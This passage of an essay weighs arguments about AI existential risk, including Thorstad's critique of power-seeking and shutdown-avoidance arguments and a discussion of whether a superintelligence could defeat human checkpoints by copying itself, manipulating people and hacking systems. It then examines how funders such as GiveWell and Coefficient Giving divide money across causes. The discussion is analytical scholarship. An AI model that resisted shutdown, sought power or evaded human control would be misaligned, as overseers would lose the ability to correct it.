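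This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of the 82 on existential risk, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The models compared each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one and found a genuine disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. They then looked for the earliest point at which the two chains conflicted. For example, LeCun thinks that design can control how AI behaves, whereas the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible, and the rest of their disagreement follows from that.

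In a version dated September 2026, Truong and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger set containing 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them on existential risk.

| Root of the disagreement | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 37% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 27% | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 19% | 19% |
| Definitions | 17% | 4% |
| Values | 1% | 11% |

Causes and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the disagreements in both versions. The last two rows differ much more between versions, so the early finding that the two sides hardly disagree about values needs caution. Part of the change may come from classification, because the 2026 values category also includes some disputes over whether a risk estimate justifies action.

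The method has other weaknesses. About 96% of the chains in the first version included unstated premises, so the models supplied part of what they were comparing. The pairs also overlap, since each pessimistic conclusion appears in 26 of them, so the 2026 version treats conclusions rather than pairs as the unit of evidence. The guests are prominent people chosen by one interviewer, so they don't represent the public or AI researchers.

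Truong and colleagues also grouped similar chains under the questions that divide the two sides. Five of those questions are:

| Question | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control? | 29 | 35 |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 12 | 16 |
| Will AI protect humanity or succeed it? | 20 | 16 |
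| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 |

In these five groups, 70 of the 115 pessimistic chains concern speed or control, so the podcast guests relied heavily on the few premises that recur in the list of ten.

Five speakers argued that other catastrophes matter more. They reasoned that climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict are near-certain or at least more credible dangers, while an AI takeover is speculative, distant or physically constrained, so people should give attention and money to the other threats first. Like Lee's comparison of budgets, this argument needs a further premise about what the money would achieve. Two of the threats also overlap with AI risk, since AI-enabled conflict is a danger from AI and "catastrophic tools" includes pathogens that people engineer with AI's help. Five other speakers, in six chains of reasoning, thought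 that advanced AI would help humanity deal with such threats, which is a reason both to want safe AI and not to delay it.

### Whether one question explains the gap

There seems to be no single question whose answer would resolve the disagreement between the concerned and the sceptical. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, brought the two sides together to examine it, but their views converged little, as Truong and colleagues note. In the 2025 version of the podcast analysis, the disagreements about causes fell under 63 questions in 12 themes, and the three largest themes accounted for slightly less than half of them.

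Even a good question may not bring the estimates closer, and whether it does can depend on how one measures the gap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a concerned forecaster puts AI risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think it depends on whether AI reaches some milestone by 2030. The concerned forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance and would move to 30% if AI reached it and 10% if not. The sceptic gives it a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% if AI reached it and 0.5% if not. If AI reaches the milestone, both become more worried, and the gap widens from 19 percentage points to 24.5. Measured in odds, however, the gap narrows, because the concerned forecaster's odds go from about 25 times the sceptic's to about 7 times.

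### The argument that AI will seek power

The most detailed recent criticism concerns the first argument on the list of ten. Its defenders often rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this runs together claims of very different strength:

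- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument depends on the last claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

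A common reply is that AI systems will not care about such things because developers will fail to give them the right goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens to some degree. For example, a system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But a system that valued green tea slightly too much would also have the wrong goals and would threaten nobody. He argues that the known failures are not nearly severe enough, and that many come from very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up its research.

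That answer is weak evidence, because a model's reply in conversation may not match what it would do during a long task. Thorstad himself also notes that a system trying to disempower humanity would have no reason to admit it.

His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. The theorem he examines most closely concerns an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does best by keeping its options open. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so in most of these cases the agent prefers to avoid it.

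Thorstad objects that we learn little about a trained system's goals by counting shuffles. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of shuffles that would lead him to commit crimes, but would not make him any more likely to become a criminal.

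He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. An agent that preferred Dreamland would be easy to make safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

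Thorstad has shown that these arguments do not establish the strong claim, but not that the claim is false. Someone who accepts his criticism should return to the estimate they would have had without the arguments, which need not be zero. A funder can also act on a weaker claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad takes as his model, requires only that *some* badly aligned systems seek power on a large scale, and even a small chance of that may be worth paying to reduce.

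Thorstad notes that doubts about AI risk make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. The size of this effect depends on how much a funder relied on the power-seeking argument. In the earlier example, that argument supported 4 of the 7 percentage points. The danger from weapons and competition would remain even if AI systems never sought power.

### Popular arguments against AI risk

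Many objections to the claim that AI poses an existential risk have appeared mainly in newspapers and interviews. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three of them as arguments with explicit premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and found all three unconvincing. One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

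Critics who make the *distraction argument* think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reply that lawmakers have continued to act on present harms, and that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Their evidence is suggestive, and they concede that some trade-offs may exist. The reply is stronger for public attention than for a foundation's budget, because a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Even if talk of extinction does distract from present harms, that doesn't show that the risk of extinction is small.

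According to the *argument from human frailty*, AI endangers humanity only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice. On this view, society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, so it need not spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if "frailty" covers every mistake that could lead to disaster, the premise is true but uninformative. If the word has a narrower meaning, some disasters may not involve frailty. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the superintelligence scenarios. For a funder, the argument mostly concerns which projects to support.

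The third objection is that humanity will pass several *checkpoints* at which it can intervene. It could decide not to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could copy itself, manipulate people and break into computer systems. This follows fairly easily from their definition of superintelligence as exceeding human performance in virtually every domain. The argument will not persuade critics who doubt that such a system is possible, or that it could operate without human infrastructure.

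Their case against the earliest checkpoint is better. Humanity would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before building it, and competing developers would all have to hold back. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined.

### Objections that relied on AI being distant

Two podcast guests argued that advanced AI may be so far off that present efforts are unlikely to affect the outcome and later generations will be better placed to act. Ten others saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and some of those who prioritised other catastrophes also relied on advanced AI being far off. One version of the checkpoints argument also depended on a long timeline, because its proponents thought a superintelligence would need people until the economy was fully automated, which they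 considered a long way off.

These objections are much weaker in 2026. AI systems now carry out long and difficult technical work with little supervision, and their abilities are still improving quickly. This makes it hard to justify leaving the problem to later generations, although it does not prove that superintelligence is near. Opinion on the podcast also shifted as AI improved. Across all the topics Truong and colleagues studied, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic were about 47% higher after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, although a change of guests may explain some of the increase.

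LeCun's objection is partly about timing, but he also expects AI to improve gradually, with safety measures developing alongside it, as they did for jet engines. Rapid progress could still come in many small steps, but there would be less time between them to find and correct mistakes.

Thorstad's objection does not depend on AI being distant, because a system can become more capable without becoming more inclined to seize power. Progress has even weakened one older concern, that an AI system would disastrously misread an instruction. One reader of the ten arguments pointed out that this was easier to imagine when computers could barely understand language. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, so better evidence on Thorstad's question comes from how capable systems behave when harming people would help them complete a task.

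## How funders have combined reasons across causes

Funders have to spend their money while people still argue about AI risk. GiveWell researches charities and recommends some of them to donors. Its *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), written by co-founder Holden Karnofsky, explains how it compared options as different as bed nets in Africa and research on responses to climate change.

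Karnofsky distinguished two ways of reaching a decision. In *sequence thinking*, someone follows one explicit model from its assumptions to its conclusion. In *cluster thinking*, someone considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and weighs these conclusions, limiting how much an uncertain perspective can count.

### GiveWell's choice between charities

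In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus and Charity B does research meant to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, or the equivalent, and then reduces each estimate to account for doubts about it. Karnofsky cuts A's estimate by 50% for weaknesses in the evidence and by another 50% for doubts about competence, which leaves a quarter. He cuts B's by 95% because the calculation is speculative, 75% because the organisation may be less competent, 80% because experts prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better record, which leaves one part in 8,000. B still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, and anyone who counts all the people who might one day live in space can easily reach a larger multiple.

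A cluster thinker uses the same information differently:

1. List the perspectives, here the cost-effectiveness estimates, the quality of each organisation, expert opinion and the record of similar charities.
2. Note which charity each perspective favours.
3. Judge how robust each verdict is, meaning how likely it is to survive more information and more thought.
4. Limit the weight of any verdict that isn't robust, however large the numbers behind it.
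5. Weigh the verdicts against one another.

The calculation for B counts only slightly in its favour, so A wins. Under this rule, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. More certain arguments can count for more, and Karnofsky told a critic that a highly certain argument can decide the matter if it shows that something is overwhelmingly important.

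Karnofsky trusted cluster thinking with decisions mainly because one bad number can ruin a long calculation. For example, the economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics (freezing one's body in the hope of later revival) from ten propositions that he considered each 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying those figures gives a chance of success between 0.1% and 11%, which might justify the price. But if the right figure for just one of the ten is 1 in 100,000, the plan is almost worthless. Karnofsky expected such errors to favour unusual plans, because forgetting a condition makes success look more likely than it is. He also pointed out that good forecasting systems combine several models without letting any one dominate.

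Karnofsky nevertheless thought the world needed more sequence thinking. It makes assumptions visible, so other people can criticise them, and it can lead to true conclusions that go against expert opinion and convention. He had resisted the case for worrying about global catastrophes because he thought it was a naive chain of logic, until he learned how much research was behind it. He recommended using sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

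GiveWell accordingly rated charities on several criteria and limited the weight of each. Similar formulas that weight factors equally often predict better than human judges, but a ranking across causes can't be checked against later outcomes. Some figures within a cause can be checked, and Karnofsky conceded that GiveWell's early estimates of the cost of saving a life had been too optimistic. Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, has since said that cost-effectiveness estimates make up at least 80% of the case for funding a programme. That is compatible with the 2014 advice if GiveWell's estimates for health programmes are robust, because Karnofsky thought the two methods converge when a calculation is robust enough.

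### Whether the two methods really differ

Some critics don't see how cluster thinking differs from sequence thinking. They argue that someone building a cost-effectiveness model can consult experts, past records and anything else relevant for each assumption in the sequence. If one model can include every consideration, cluster thinking seems to add nothing. Real organisations can also be hard to classify. Ben Todd thought it might be unfair to treat the Copenhagen Consensus, a project that ranks policies by costs and benefits, as an example of sequence thinking, because a panel of economists decided its final ranking and used cost-benefit ratios as only one input. Karnofsky answered that it was still about as close to pure sequence thinking as real organisations generally come.

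Karnofsky agreed that both methods can use the same considerations. They differ in how doubt affects the result. Suppose the best estimate of benefit is 1 for each of two programmes, but the plausible range is 0 to 2 for one and −99 to 101 for the other. A model that uses only best estimates treats the two alike.

A better model would pull each estimate towards its prior value, the remedy that commenters on Christiano's post discussed. If that value is zero and both the prior beliefs and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is

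corrected estimate = estimate × s² / (s² + e²),

where s is how widely programmes usually vary and e is the likely size of the error. Suppose s is 1 and each error is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 10,000 shrinks to 0.0001. The more extreme claim ends up with less influence, which is stricter than Karnofsky's limit.

So the critics are right that a single model can do what cluster thinking does. But this model assumes a bell curve, on which a programme 10,000 times better than usual is practically impossible. If programmes sometimes do differ that much, the model should shrink the larger estimate much less. The cost per year of life saved varied by more than a factor of 10,000 among the American life-saving measures in the 1995 study, so one can't dismiss such gaps as absurd.

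Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, objected that a limit can stop an important discovery from affecting a decision. Suppose a charity that promotes space colonisation already scores 5 out of 5 for potential impact when people believe that nothing exists beyond the solar system. Astronomers then find that the universe is 10²² times larger. The score stays at 5, so the decision doesn't change. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking leads to fewer mistakes, but that they occur where the most is at stake. Karnofsky answered that an ideal reasoner might well react to the discovery in the same way.

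Other readers worried that cluster thinking could lead to rationalisation. Karnofsky named Sinick's "many weak arguments" as an idea closely related to cluster thinking, and someone with ten reasons can dismiss the loss of any one of them. Nick Beckstead thought a careful cluster thinker should re-examine the other nine each time one fails.

### When one perspective is far more extreme

Suppose a funder gives a weight of 0.1 to a perspective on which AI risk is 10,000 times as valuable as a rival cause. The funder's other perspectives have a total weight of 0.9, and on them the rival is ten times as valuable as AI risk.

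| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the ratio of AI risk to the rival | 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 0.1 | AI risk is worth about 1,000 times as much |
| Average the ratio of the rival to AI risk | 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 10 | The rival is worth about 9 times as much |
| Take a weighted vote | 0.1 against 0.9 | The rival wins |

The first two rows use the same opinions and weights but contradict each other because they use different units. The first row sets the value of a grant to the rival at 1 on every perspective, so all the disagreement is about the value of a grant for AI risk. The second row sets the value of a grant for AI risk at 1 instead, which moves all the disagreement to the value of a grant to the rival.

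Suppose a funder is comparing AI risk with malaria nets, and everyone agrees that a grant for nets saves 100 lives. A grant for AI risk is then worth a million lives on one perspective and ten on each of the others. The average is about 100,000, so AI risk ranks higher. If everyone instead agreed that a grant for AI risk was worth 100 lives, a grant for nets would be worth a hundredth of a life on the first perspective and 1,000 lives on each of the others. The average would be 900, so nets would rank higher.

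The first version is more realistic for malaria nets, whose effects people understand fairly well. If the rival cause is as uncertain as AI risk, neither value is fixed, and the funder has to estimate both in a common unit under each perspective. AI risk then has the higher expected value unless the majority's estimate of the rival is more than about 1,200 times the minority's. Comparing the two causes directly doesn't remove this difficulty, because the disagreement is about the ratio between their values.

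A vote avoids the choice of units by ignoring how large each claimed advantage is. The extreme perspective would have the same influence if it put AI risk ahead by 1% instead of by a factor of 10,000. Beckstead wanted a procedure in which one uncertain reason, such as the possibility of a nuclear meltdown, could outweigh several certain but trivial ones, such as rudeness. Cluster thinking partly allows this, because it limits the influence of large claims without ignoring their size.

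Extreme ratios can also come from careless comparisons. Carl Shulman, another commenter, observed that people often count effects on future generations for one cause and leave them out for another. A funder who finds a ratio of 10,000 should check that it counts the same kinds of effects for both causes before deciding how to average.

### Open Philanthropy's division among worldviews

Karnofsky faced the problem again at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with far more money to allocate. In 2016 he described its policy of *worldview diversification*, putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the organisation finds highly plausible. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, improving the lives of farm animals or reducing the risk of global catastrophes.

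He gave very different figures for two of these causes. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, by GiveWell's estimate, while campaigns to change companies' practices could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of human life should then consider the campaigns 10,000 times as good per dollar as the foundation's work. Someone who values it a hundredth as much should still consider them 100 times as good, and someone who thinks hens don't matter morally should consider them worthless.

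Karnofsky acknowledged that if one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right appears to justify giving it all the money. Open Philanthropy divided its money among worldviews anyway, mainly because of diminishing returns. Karnofsky thought that in fields such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a grant under the best does five times as much good as a grant under any other. Suppose also that giving one worldview ten times as much money does only twice as much good. Ten equal grants, one under each worldview, then do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting all the money behind the best does 2 × 5 = 10. On these assumptions, concentrating is better only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that a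 gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, but he believed, on the basis of something like cluster thinking, that the plausible worldviews were much closer than that in expected value. So the argument does not work against someone who takes the factor of 10,000 at face value.

Another of Karnofsky's arguments holds even if people can't compare the worldviews at all. If people with different values had to agree on a rule for spending before they knew which of them would be rich, they would probably agree to share the money. If tenfold spending only doubles the good, a rich person who gives nine tenths of the money to the others' causes loses half of what they could have achieved for their own, while the others gain a great deal. Karnofsky also wanted staff with experience in several causes, so that the organisation could expand quickly in whichever one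 later looked best.

However, Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets can rule out trades that would benefit every worldview. Suppose the AI team chooses a grant worth 10 points for AI safety over one worth 9 for AI safety and 5 for health. The health team chooses a grant worth 10 points for health over one worth 9 for health and 5 for AI safety. If each team had taken the grant it rejected, each cause would have gained 14 points instead of 10. Sempere considers letting the teams trade, or having them agree in advance on an exchange rate between their goals. An agreed rate would prevent the waste, but setting one requires much of the comparison that separate budgets are meant to avoid.

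### The same funder in 2026

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 but described its mission as unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). According to its *Worldview diversification*, the organisation still divides its resources because it finds several worldviews plausible and thinks none is clearly much better than the others.

In late 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. GiveWell reported that Coefficient Giving expected them to receive a little over 10% of its giving that year. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised the commitment to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that it did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in future, from its main funder and others, and wanted to fund the best available programmes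 now and help them grow. That money may never arrive, but Coefficient Giving preferred to act on the information it had and adjust later.

AI was a secondary reason. The organisation is rapidly expanding its work on AI, but it expects that safe, transformative AI could make the world much richer and so reduce the future need for health aid. That is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. Others treat rapid AI progress as a reason to leave global health altogether.

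Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving uses a common unit. In 2026 it lowered its minimum standard, so that a health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for every $100. It tries to keep this standard level with GiveWell's, because if the two differed, it could do more good by moving money from one set of grants to the other. It does not describe a similar exchange rate between health and AI risk.

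Two of its leaders disagree about whether one of the reasons for the increase overlaps with another they have already counted. One thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants add a modest amount of worldview diversification to a portfolio of riskier ones. The other thinks the common standard already covers this.

Researchers can test parts of the decision. In a large randomised trial, for example, mass treatment with an antibiotic reduced child mortality by about 14%, and Coefficient Giving now funds that treatment for infants in Burkina Faso. But no trial can show whether Coefficient Giving divided its funding correctly between health and AI risk.

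### Attitudes to risk

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to do good on a large scale, questioned whether funders should maximise expected value. It examined three kinds of risk aversion, which don't all favour the same cause.

In an invented example, a funder chooses between two grants. One does 50 units of good for certain. The other lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy 100,000 units, from 10% to 9.9%. Rethink Priorities mentions squaring the probability of the better outcome as one way to model risk aversion. Which grant this favours depends on whether "outcome" means the state of the world or the difference that the grant makes.

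| Attitude | Value of reducing the risk | Value of the certain benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | 100 | 50 |
| Avoid bad states of the world | 180 | 50 |
| Avoid making no difference | 0.1 | 50 |

In the second row, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 90% to 90.1%, and squaring both figures widens the gap between them. In the third row, the grant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a difference, and squaring that chance reduces it to one in a million. Both funders are cautious, but the one in the second row worries about a catastrophe and the one in the third about wasting money.

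The third kind of aversion is to ambiguous probabilities. If nobody can tell whether the grant would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points or not at all, a funder who plans for the less favourable possibility will value the grant at zero. This aversion seems the most relevant to AI risk, where there is little evidence about what the money achieves.

Rethink Priorities also tested the belief that expected value clearly favours preventing existential catastrophes. When it counted only the next few generations, this work was about as cost-effective as animal welfare work and probably at most ten times as cost-effective as global health work. Much larger estimates usually assume a "time of perils", in which humanity faces great danger now but will be much safer if it survives. The assumption matters because survival is worth less if the danger never ends. With a 10% risk of extinction in every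 century, humanity would last an average of nine more centuries after surviving this one. If the risk instead fell to 0.01% a century after this one, the average would be nearly 10,000 centuries.

These studies show how much depends on the assumptions, but they don't establish that risk aversion is reasonable. One commenter pointed out that risk-averse rules have odd implications too, and sometimes favour an option that is worse than an alternative whatever one's attitude to risk. Another thought that most people who had considered the question carefully and still preferred global health weren't averse to risk, but put less trust in expected-value calculations, as Karnofsky did.

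### Combining moral theories

Rethink Priorities has also argued that the philosophical evidence for ranking causes is too weak to justify much confidence. A comparison between malaria nets and AI safety depends on questions such as how much future people matter. Philosophers test answers to such questions against imagined cases, and every answer has implications that many people reject. If biologists had argued for decades about ten theories of how life began, with no decisive experiment in prospect, an outsider should not be more than 50% confident in any one of them. Rethink Priorities thinks that many questions about causes are in a similar state.

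Its researchers built a tool that combines the recommendations of several moral theories, and found that the method of combination could matter more than the theories. With the same beliefs and projects, some methods allocated at least 75% of the money to global health, others to animal welfare, and others to preventing global catastrophes. Under one voting method, adding a tenth project to a list of nine changed the result substantially.

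That is a good argument against certainty, but a weaker one for dividing the money. If returns don't diminish, a funder who only leans towards one cause still does best in expectation by giving it all the money. To divide the money, the funder needs a further reason, such as risk aversion or Karnofsky's argument about returns.

The most prominent method for combining moral theories is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An act's choiceworthiness is how strong the moral reasons for it are according to a particular theory. The method multiplies this by the probability that the theory is true and adds the results across theories. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives the example of someone who could lie to avoid trivial social awkwardness. This person assigns a probability of one third to Kantian ethics, which forbids the lie, and two thirds to utilitarianism,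 which slightly favours it.

| Act | Kantian ethics (1/3) | Utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

Under the rule, this person should tell the truth, even though they think lying is twice as likely to be right, because much more is at stake if Kantian ethics is correct. On these numbers, the same would be true if they gave Kantian ethics a probability of only 1%. For a version of Kantian ethics with stakes a thousand times higher, a probability of one in 100,000 would be enough.

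Baker objects that this lets extreme theories dominate. For any moral theory, one can describe another with the same verdicts and the same reasons for them, but with far higher stakes. There is little evidence against the more extreme version except intuition, so it's hard to rule out. If its stakes are high enough, it will determine the overall verdict, however improbable it is.

One remedy is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values across the options. With two options, this turns the calculation into a weighted vote, and the person in the example should lie. But Baker thinks rescaling discards too much. Someone might be undecided between the philosopher Peter Singer's demanding view of what the rich owe the poor and a jokey religion that recommends taking it easy. It seems right for them to give more of their time and money to the poor, because much more is at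 stake if Singer is right, but after rescaling the two views would have equal influence.

The rule also requires a common scale for comparing the theories, which is the problem of units again. Baker concludes that the rule is much less plausible than its rivals, such as following the theory one finds most probable or letting imaginary delegates for each theory bargain. Neither of these rivals lets improbable theories dominate the decision, although the first ignores every theory except the most probable one.

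Extreme theories do not necessarily favour work on AI risk. Baker's examples include longtermism, which holds that the effects of present choices on countless future people usually matter most, and theories that absolutely forbid certain acts, such as murder. A funder who deferred to extreme theories would have to consider both. Price also pointed out that the usual estimates of AI risk are far from tiny, although the chance that any one grant prevents a catastrophe may be tiny.

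### Whether to concentrate on AI

Some people now hold that short AI timelines, meaning that transformative AI will arrive soon, make other causes pointless. Safe AI will solve the other problems, unsafe AI will kill everyone, or AI will change the world so much that present plans will be useless. Rethink Priorities has replied to each version:

- **AI will solve it.** Many problems need political and cultural change as well as inventions. AI could make alternatives to meat cheaper, for instance, but it could also make factory farming more profitable. Even if AI did solve a problem in five years, the benefits in the meantime would still count.
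- **AI will kill everyone.** If the chance of that is 10%, work on other causes keeps its value in the remaining 90% of cases.
- **Wait until things settle.** If the future is too unpredictable for work on other causes, it may be too unpredictable for much of the work on AI too.

Some work outside AI could even become more valuable. If AI spreads the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, restricting access to the ingredients becomes more important.

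These replies defeat the claim that other causes are worthless, but a commenter objected that the better argument for concentrating on AI is that AI matters more, not that other causes matter less. Rethink Priorities had deliberately left that comparison aside. A moderate version of the original claim could also change decisions. If a cause was twice as good as work on AI and short timelines remove 70% of its value, it still has value but is only 0.6 times as good as work on AI.

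80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI matters more. The argument has five steps: AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields, this could transform society, the change could be extremely fast, it would bring major dangers, including existential ones, and work on those dangers is neglected but can make progress.

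This argument is an example of sequence thinking, so it would be weaker if any step failed. 80,000 Hours defends the conclusion by arguing that some dangers, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, could justify the work even if AI never transforms society. It also thinks people should prepare for a rapid transformation even if the chance of one is only about 10%. Recent progress in AI makes the early steps seem more plausible.

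The evidence that AI risk is neglected is a comparison of staff numbers. 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important dangers from advanced AI, whereas the World Health Organization alone employs more than 8,000. This comparison suggests that one more person could make a large difference, but it doesn't show how large. 80,000 Hours concedes that uncertainty about how fast AI will change the world makes it harder to weigh AI risk against problems such as factory farming.

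80,000 Hours' advice can be right for an individual even if Coefficient Giving is right to divide its money. Someone who split their career among ten fields would lose expertise. One more researcher also hardly changes the returns in a field of several thousand, so the argument from diminishing returns barely applies to an individual. The argument applies more strongly to 80,000 Hours, because many readers may act on the same advice.
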